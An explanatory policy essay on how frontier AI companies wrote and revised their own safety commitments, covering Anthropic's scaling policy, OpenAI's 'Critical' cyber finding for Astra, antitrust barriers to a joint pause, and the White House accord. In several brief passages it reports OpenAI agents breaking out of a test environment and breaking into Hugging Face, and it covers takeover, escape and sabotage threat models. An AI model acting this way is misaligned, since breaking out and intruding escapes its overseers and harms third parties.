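Frontier AI developers wrote many of their own safety duties, whereas carmakers got most of theirs from Congress and social media companies are getting theirs from parliaments and juries. Since 2023, the AI developers have published policies in which they promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards as those abilities grow. In these policies, unlike in the extinction statement that several of their leaders signed, they specify measures and agree to carry them out, though they can also rewrite the policies.

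### How a safety policy works

A company describes a level of ability that would be dangerous, called a threshold, and tests whether new models have reached it. If one has, the company must add the safeguards it promised for that threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could have done using the tools of 2021. OpenAI tests what a model knows about each stage of making a biological weapon, from idea to release, including how to solve problems in the laboratory.

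OpenAI promises to protect a model that reaches its "High" threshold against theft and to have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. If a model reaches that threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The company therefore designs the tests, judges the results and decides what happens if a model reaches the danger level. It brings in outside testers when it thinks a model needs them and they are available.

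Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on those of biological laboratories, but nobody had the power over an AI company that NIH had over the laboratories it funded.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made the first joint commitments at the White House on 21 July 2023. The eight voluntary commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and investing in protecting unreleased model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Nine more companies joined over the next year.

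In 2025 Jennifer Wang and her colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. This method gives no credit for undisclosed measures, and some of those companies may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. But a company that doesn't disclose its precautions also gives its rivals no reason to match them.

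Sixteen companies, again including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised more at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. If they could not keep a risk below its threshold, they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". Several missed the deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in time but missed its own deadline for finishing it.

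By March 2026 twelve companies had published such policies, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research organisation GovAI. SaferAI, a French non-profit, had graded twelve policies in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%, and a policy combining the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52%. Most companies had written the policy they promised at Seoul without specifying the capabilities at which they would pause development, which could be the most expensive commitment to keep.

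### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the last. Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

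Anthropic's commitments had an exception in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI might help to prevent. Anthropic broadened it in 2024. If a rival had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would then urge the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle, although few readers seem to have understood them that way.

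The policy did change what Anthropic did. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people of modest skill and resources from making chemical or biological weapons. To meet its own standard, it built classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. No law required this at the time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and some companies later added similar classifiers. Anthropic (2026) counts all of this among the policy's successes, along with its influence on laws that require companies to publish safety policies. These are mostly changes in conduct, and nobody knows how many attacks, if any, the classifiers prevented.

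Anthropic also loosened the policy over time, with a plausible reason for each change. In its account of the first year, Anthropic (2026) admits to small lapses, including a round of tests that it finished three days late. The next version allowed six months between rounds instead of three, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to stop. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards, so a few disloyal employees mattered less.

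### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that dropped the language implying a pause. The new policy separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to carry out whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic gave three main reasons, and the first was that its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing such tests does not show that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies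 and governments to act, but its uncertain results persuaded hardly anyone.

Anthropic also complained that government had moved slowly and that American politics now favoured competitiveness over safety. It argued that one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone. The research institute RAND grades the security of model weights from SL1, which would stop amateurs, to SL5, which would stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

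To make up for the lost promise, Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some that it uses only internally. If it proceeds partly because rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, its board and an independent trust must approve the report. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding goals that vary in difficulty. In April 2026 the company marked as complete a goal that required it only to launch some ambitious security projects. A harder goal was to build an internal method that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic assessed its own success on both goals, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed the harder one in October, nearly three months early.

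### One safeguard changes lists

The protection of model weights is an example of this split. RAND's SL4 is meant to keep weights safe from most state-backed hackers. Anthropic's old policy would have required the company to meet SL4 at a future threshold, under the name "ASL-4 security standard". Williams and Freund point out that since version 3.0, SL4 has appeared only among the recommendations for the industry. It remains there in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

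| What AI can do | What Anthropic plans whatever others do | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that misuse or theft will not make catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Replace the rare experts needed to make new ones | Apply those protections to more uses and warn policymakers of specific threats | The same argument to a higher standard, probably with security near SL4 |
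| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Security research, records of all critical development work, tests of its models' behaviour, outside review of Risk Reports | Probably security near SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic's evidence gives this change little support. SL5 is impossible today, which is a good reason not to promise it, but Anthropic dropped the SL4 requirement. Its argument for doing so has to be about cost and competition. Williams and Freund think the company concluded that meeting some of its old commitments on its own would be prohibitively expensive.

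*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold in the last row of the table, "based on what we expect from future models". It had not concluded that any current model met it. Anthropic says every frontier developer should probably have security near SL4 at this threshold, but its policy does not require Anthropic to have it. Anthropic's security may still be good, but the policy no longer makes further development depend on it.

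The same threshold supports Anthropic's complaint about ambiguity. The company counts it as met if, among other things, AI research by machines doubles the pace of progress. It clarified the definition in April and revised it in July, when it decided that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's private evidence. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If well-informed reviewers can differ by four months about when a company crosses a threshold, a promise to stop there leaves much room for judgement.

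### Was it a broken promise?

Critics say that Anthropic let people believe it would stop, then changed the rules as stopping became more likely. The 2024 wording supports them, and in October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had published a post titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. The timing also looks bad, because two weeks before version 3.0 the company wrote that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Under the old policy, once its models reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed the threshold, though by then Anthropic had voluntarily started publishing reports on the risk of sabotage.

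Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. Before joining Anthropic, he was a prominent advocate of "if-then commitments", the principle behind the original policy. Williams and Freund quote him acknowledging that the biggest change in the new version is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. He stresses how much effort even the ASL-3 protections took, and thinks that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Anthropic also argued that the old policy created a bad incentive, because a company has a reason to find that a model has not quite crossed a threshold if admitting that it has would mean very costly safeguards or a pause.

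That last argument is strong because the company does its own testing. It would be much weaker if outsiders decided when a model had crossed a threshold.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later changed their minds. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind, or kept the promise and used the footnote, which would have tempted it to play down the risk it was adding. They prefer the third option, which was to admit that it would not pause and to report more openly. They also value the Risk Reports because no other frontier developer explains its decisions in such a structured way, and they note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard.

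The critics' worries are serious too. A pause by a leading company would have been a believable signal of danger because it would have hurt the company, and it might have moved governments. A report that concludes the risks are too high but justifies a release anyway will not have that effect. Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and may weaken theirs without adding the reports. If the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had by then. The critics also suggest promises that would have demanded little of Anthropic, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

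The charge that Anthropic broke its promise is about half right. The company never promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did, and the footnote was public. But the footnote described an exception, and the company did little to correct people who took the promise at face value. It has since said that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, and it delayed training its next model in November, as Amodei explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But this does not commit the company to pausing, and rivals cannot plan around it.

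### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also attach conditions to their promises. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The full framework is stricter than the headline suggests, because OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and then meet several further conditions. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework described certain safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, and said the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

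| Policy | What triggers the clause | What the company may or must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its own |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It clearly leads in automating AI research | It must delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
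| Anthropic, 2026 | All rivals at or near that level can make this argument | It must match their overall protection or delay |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar safeguards | It may not adopt some of its own |

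OpenAI starts from a high standard and may lower it, while Anthropic now starts from a lower standard and must raise it if other companies raise theirs. Anthropic's arrangement is worse if no company changes its standard, because its default is weaker. But if every company had a clause like OpenAI's, they could all end up with standards just above those of the least careful developer in the world.

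Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's clearly better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost. This promise is useful for improvements that cost little, but it does not require Anthropic to delay a model to make them.

### When OpenAI reached "Critical"

OpenAI's policy was tested in August 2026, when the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's agents had also just broken out of a test environment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company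 meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI took these steps without waiting for its rivals, and gave no sign of using the policy's clause about them.

Even so, OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under the new security rules, although its policy was to halt development of "Critical" models. OpenAI could defend this, since it had not yet confirmed the finding and had to halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the policy had not said what those safeguards were, as a critic noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", and on 18 August it was still promising a revision.

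On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model met the threshold. It later released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, described in a *Safety overview*. The policy slowed OpenAI down and made it improve its security. It also left OpenAI to write the safety standard when it had a finished, or nearly finished, model to sell.

### When it makes sense to wait for rivals

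Whether it is prudent to make a safeguard conditional on what competitors do depends on how much the safeguard achieves when only one company has it. Suppose four companies hold equally dangerous models, and hackers have a 2% chance each year of stealing each one. The chance that they steal at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. If one company makes its weights impossible to steal, the chance falls to 5.9%. That company has removed about a quarter of the risk by itself, so it has no good reason to wait.

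But hackers working for a government can choose their target. If they choose the company with the weakest security and nearly always succeed there, strong security at three companies achieves little until the fourth has it too. A rival that publishes the weights of an equally capable model makes theft pointless. These cases resemble the earlier example of three racing companies, and Anthropic's argument is sound in them, provided the safeguard is also so expensive that a careful company would lose its place at the frontier.

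The argument does not apply to every safeguard. If a company catches its own model sabotaging its research, the rest of the world is safer whatever its rivals are doing. Anthropic's lists partly reflect this difference. It includes record-keeping and tests of its own models among the things it will do regardless of its rivals, and it also expects to keep meeting its industry-wide recommendations on sabotage.

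Even a sensible condition can leave every company waiting for the others. Anthropic must match its rivals once they have all shown that they can contain the risk, and Google DeepMind may hold off until others adopt similar safeguards. Both could follow their policies for years without either acting. Each could sincerely blame the other, since each judges for itself whether its rivals have done enough and has a commercial interest in finding that they have not. Anthropic's clause about being in the lead avoids this by requiring the company to act first when it is ahead. But the clause applies only when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, which is hard to get because companies keep their unreleased models secret.

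Anthropic thinks that outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough. The companies could start smaller, before any law requires it. One of them could offer to reach SL4 by a certain date if two named rivals agreed to do the same and one auditor checked all three. Even if the rivals refused, their refusal would be public. None of the three companies' clauses names a rival, a date or an auditor.

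## AI companies and the US government in 2026: each asks the other to act

In June 2026, Anthropic came a little closer to offering its rivals a deal. In an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors, it wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This was weaker than a promise. Felstead (2026) also noted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American law is hostile to agreements between competitors to hold back their products, so Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against such an agreement.

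In September, Anthropic's chief executive asked the US government for help. Officials replied that the companies could slow down on their own. By early December, each side had taken on some smaller tasks, but nobody had accepted responsibility for slowing the whole industry.

### A resignation and an essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he had left Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives". He had worked there for four months at most, according to The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), but his post drew 165 million views. Evan Hubinger, who still worked on safety at Anthropic, called the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade "low" but put it at up to 10%, according to Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026). Members of Congress begged the Speaker of the House not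 to send them home before they had done something about AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. He wanted companies to keep training models but to take long enough to make each one safe, and thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

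His plan had three steps, with different tasks for companies and governments.

| Step | What he asked of companies | What he asked of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents | Require every frontier developer to do this |
| Coordination among democracies | Agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Mediate the talks or at least make them possible, with a narrow antitrust waiver for some of them |
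| Global coordination | No separate task | Try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance |

Anthropic committed immediately to the first step, embedding evaluators, regardless of what its rivals did. That makes the essay a much more useful warning than the employees' July statement, which gave the companies nothing to do. But embedded evaluators only observe, so any actual slowing would come from the second step, which depended on both the rivals and the government.

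Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the rivals responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Only Altman took on a task. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Berkowitz doubted whether the companies meant the same thing by "slow".

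### The government's replies

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology and ran AI policy at the White House until March, replied that night (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they could set its pace whenever they liked. He said they should stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability. If they did nothing without the government, he wrote, everyone would know that they had only wanted to shape regulation in their own favour.

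President Trump was blunter, saying on 13 September that the dire warnings were exaggerated and blaming "negative forces" for them (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The next day, the third in a row on which he resisted calls for safety rules, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). In the same post he claimed that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies. If so, it could have used that power to do some of what Amodei asked.

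On 21 September Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, gave the fullest version of the administration's position. He told CNBC that the break-in at Hugging Face was the responsibility of OpenAI's management and that the government would not absolve AI companies of their duties. "They can slow down any time they want to," he said. He also accused them of announcing a 10% chance of destroying the world and then asking for a "liability shield", which he called good business for them and bad for Americans. (Hubinger had said "low" and given 10% as a maximum.)

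There is a good argument for holding the developers responsible. They chose to build the technology, expect to profit from it and know more about it than any official. If the government approved each model, a company whose model caused a disaster could point to the approval, and the public might well excuse the company. A company can also stop its own work without permission, as OpenAI did in August when it halted some of its training for two weeks.

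Governments have also made the bargain that Bessent described. American companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations without protection from lawsuits, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. It capped liability for an accident at $560 million, of which taxpayers would cover up to $500 million, and the industry went on to build reactors.

Sacks prefers product liability as the remedy, but no company could pay for the sort of catastrophe that Amodei and Coxon fear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but insufficient on its own.

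### Had the companies asked for a liability shield?

Amodei had asked for something else. An antitrust waiver would protect companies from lawsuits over their talks with one another. It would not help a company whose model injured someone. Even a hostile reader found no request for a shield in the September essay. In *The Patriot Post*, the columnist Erick Erickson complained that Amodei had said nothing about product liability at all. (By Erickson's own account, most of that column is the work of Anthropic's model Claude.)

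Bessent may have been thinking of Sacks's other complaint, that official approval can shield companies from liability even if nobody calls it a shield. In 2008, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally could not sue under state law over the safety of a medical device that federal regulators had approved in advance, because Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements. An AI law could have the same effect if Congress included a similar bar.

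In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz quotes this passage and agrees with it. The essay came ten weeks after Bessent's accusation, so it can't show what Anthropic wanted in September, but it does show that Anthropic's present proposal excludes a liability shield.

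The accusation fits OpenAI better. Earlier in 2026, it supported an Illinois bill that would protect frontier developers from liability for the most serious harms, including mass deaths, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. Bessent was wrong to treat one company's request to a state, made some months earlier, as the industry's response to its own warnings in September.

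### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the reasons for them. If the three bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, the price will rise, and they can't defend the agreement by arguing that eating less bread is healthier. Felstead thinks a court might treat a joint pause in AI development the same way, because in form it is an agreement to limit output.

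Safety might not count as a defence even if the court did weigh reasons. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe, since engineers who competed on price would do worse work. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

There are reasons to be strict about companies agreeing to develop a technology more slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that would have reduced exhaust pollution, and the companies settled. Their agreement left the public breathing dirtier air.

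AI companies' legal risk depends on how they arrange the pause. A company that stops by itself has made no agreement, so Bessent is right about the law for a single company. Companies that sign a pact, check on one another and punish violations run the greatest risk. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests would determine when it had to stop. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. Firm commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also the best evidence of an unlawful agreement.

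Sacks told the companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence but refused them the antitrust waiver that would make such an agreement legally safe. His encouragement would not protect them, because private customers and state attorneys general can bring antitrust cases whatever federal officials think. On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) mentions the possible harm to paying subscribers. The plaintiffs want three times their losses and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

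The plaintiffs relied on the companies' public statements. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the replies as acceptance, and his request for a waiver as proof that he knew the risk. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and a colleague then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety fears are fake. Musk and Hassabis praised the essay but promised nothing specific, so their replies seem weak evidence of a conspiracy, but the weeks of private talks may be harder to explain.

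So the companies' claim that they can't coordinate alone is largely sound. Felstead writes that if a law obliged every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. CFC makers gave up their product together because a treaty and national laws required it. The government could also take a much smaller step. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have been consulting on new guidance for collaboration between competitors, and they could use it to say which safety agreements a court should judge on their merits.

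A waiver would still need narrow terms. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Felstead is much more sympathetic but also opposes any general exemption, and wants conditions that would stop companies from using safety talks to hide ordinary collusion. Much of what Amodei wanted from companies needs no waiver. Any of them can let evaluators in, delay its own models or publish a design for verifying a pause without an agreement with a rival.

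### The accord of 29 September

Trump then invited the companies to the White House. On 29 September, six of them signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord left room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

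The companies thus accepted the duty that Bessent said was theirs, without the slower pace that Amodei had wanted. Amodei was more positive, writing in November that the accord supported industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators and that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators of its own.

On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the accord, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before the auditors have common standards to apply. But these commitments are still better than most promises AI developers have made, because they name the companies and set a date, so anyone can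 check in January whether each company has an auditor.

### Should companies write their own rules?

Dave Karpf thinks all of this leaves the wrong people in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere and likes his proposals in the abstract. But he objects that they all benefit Anthropic, which already follows many of the practices it wants the government to impose on others, and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

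Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors and that banks listen to them for fear of large fines. Evaluators at Anthropic would have no law or threat of fines to back them. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth of that for studying the same models alongside Anthropic's staff to apply for jobs there eventually. If they earn as much, he expects the money to come from people who have also invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001.

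This argument is persuasive about evaluators who depend on the company's goodwill. Yet Amodei had also called on governments to require evaluators, so he and Karpf agree that the law should require them but disagree about who should write it. Noah (2026) shares Karpf's view in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*. He calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

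Sacks is just as suspicious of the companies' motives, but he fears that they will use regulation to keep out competitors, and would rather leave policing them to courts and customers. Karpf's concern is that the companies will escape regulation with real force, and he mentions an argument by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could do much more with its existing powers. The administration sided with Sacks on regulation and ended up with the companies policing themselves, the result Karpf most wanted to avoid.

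### The proposals of 30 November

By the end of November, Congress had passed no law in response. Amodei then published a second essay outlining one in five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the government could also block training or releases.

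Amodei went well beyond what his company had proposed in June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for developers to publish test results and regular risk reports and to bring in independent evaluators. A government that can forbid a training run threatens Anthropic's business much more than one that requires reports, which counts somewhat against Karpf's view that the proposals all favour the company. Amodei still called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He also thought states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

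Sacks again called Amodei's outline regulatory capture. He wrote that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large lab with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small, specialised models can't. A $5 million audit would matter little to Anthropic but could bankrupt a start-up with $10 million in the bank. That is a good reason to exempt small developers, but it hardly justifies exempting Anthropic, and the outline is for frontier AI.

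On the same day, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A lab would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman argued that even an AI with exactly the goals its makers intended could escape human control if it was far beyond human understanding.

A limit needs a unit of measurement. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words that actually come next in a passage. Its perplexity is

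(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. A lab could presumably stop improving its model's predictions just short of the limit and then use trial and reward to make the model far better at hacking. Kaplan nevertheless published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. If the labs settle on a limit, they will face Felstead's problem again, because a private agreement to build nothing above it would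 restrict output.

### Six weeks

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January at the earliest, so that the company could improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller research projects would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to impose.

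*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or less than half a day for each week that Anthropic waits. Research continues inside the company during the delay, and its rivals have not promised to wait. The estimate depends on the forecasters' assumptions. It also excludes whatever Anthropic learns about security and alignment in those weeks, though that learning was the purpose of the delay.

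Bessent could cite the delay as proof that a company can slow down whenever it wants, and Amodei could cite the estimate as proof that one company slowing down does little good. Both would be right. Gaining an extra year or two would take far more than a series of such delays by one developer.

The government did take up part of Amodei's third step. In September the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help after an accident, but Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and a hotline does not extend that lead or give China a reason to slow down too.

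The tasks that the two sides had discussed stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Task | Who has accepted it | By when | What follows if it is not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators access like an employee's | Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic has begun; Altman set no date in September | Criticism, but no penalty |
| Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | The six companies in the accord | 31 December 2026 | Embarrassment, since the accord is only "morally binding" |
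| Produce minimum standards for internal controls | The parties to the accord | 31 January 2027 | Auditors have no common standards to apply |
| Delay the next large training run | Anthropic | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Nothing; the company can start when it chooses |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Anthropic, as an experiment | With each new frontier model | Nothing |
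| Agree on limits to capabilities | Nobody; OpenAI proposed them and Anthropic offered to help with measurement | No date | Each company sets its own limits |
| Make it lawful for companies to slow down together | Nobody | No date | Companies that try may face lawsuits |
| Pass a federal law with power to block training or releases | Nobody | No date | Nobody can make an unwilling company slow down |
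| Coordinate with China | The US government, in part, through the hotline | Agreed in September 2026 | Fear of losing the lead limits any slowdown |
| Pay for harm that AI causes | The companies, under existing law | Already applies | Courts can award damages, up to what a company can pay |

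## Whom experts, the public and the law hold responsible for AI risks

While AI companies and the White House argued over who should slow the technology down, researchers asked who should deal with its risks. Experts mostly name developers and governments. Americans gave similar answers in one recent survey but not in an earlier one. Legislators have also focused on developers, though they more often require a company to publish a safety plan than to make its models safer. A deployer or user may still be held responsible for a fault that only the developer could have found.

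### The experts' ratings

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries the same questions in three rounds. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, see one another's, and can then change their answers. The 24 risks ranged from fraud and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

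For each risk, the experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI had a median score of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies on most of them. Affected stakeholders (consumers, employees and others who live with AI's effects) mostly scored 2 or 3. Yet the experts rated these people and AI users as the most vulnerable, at 4 or 5 out of 5 on nearly every risk. One expert wrote that affected stakeholders "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

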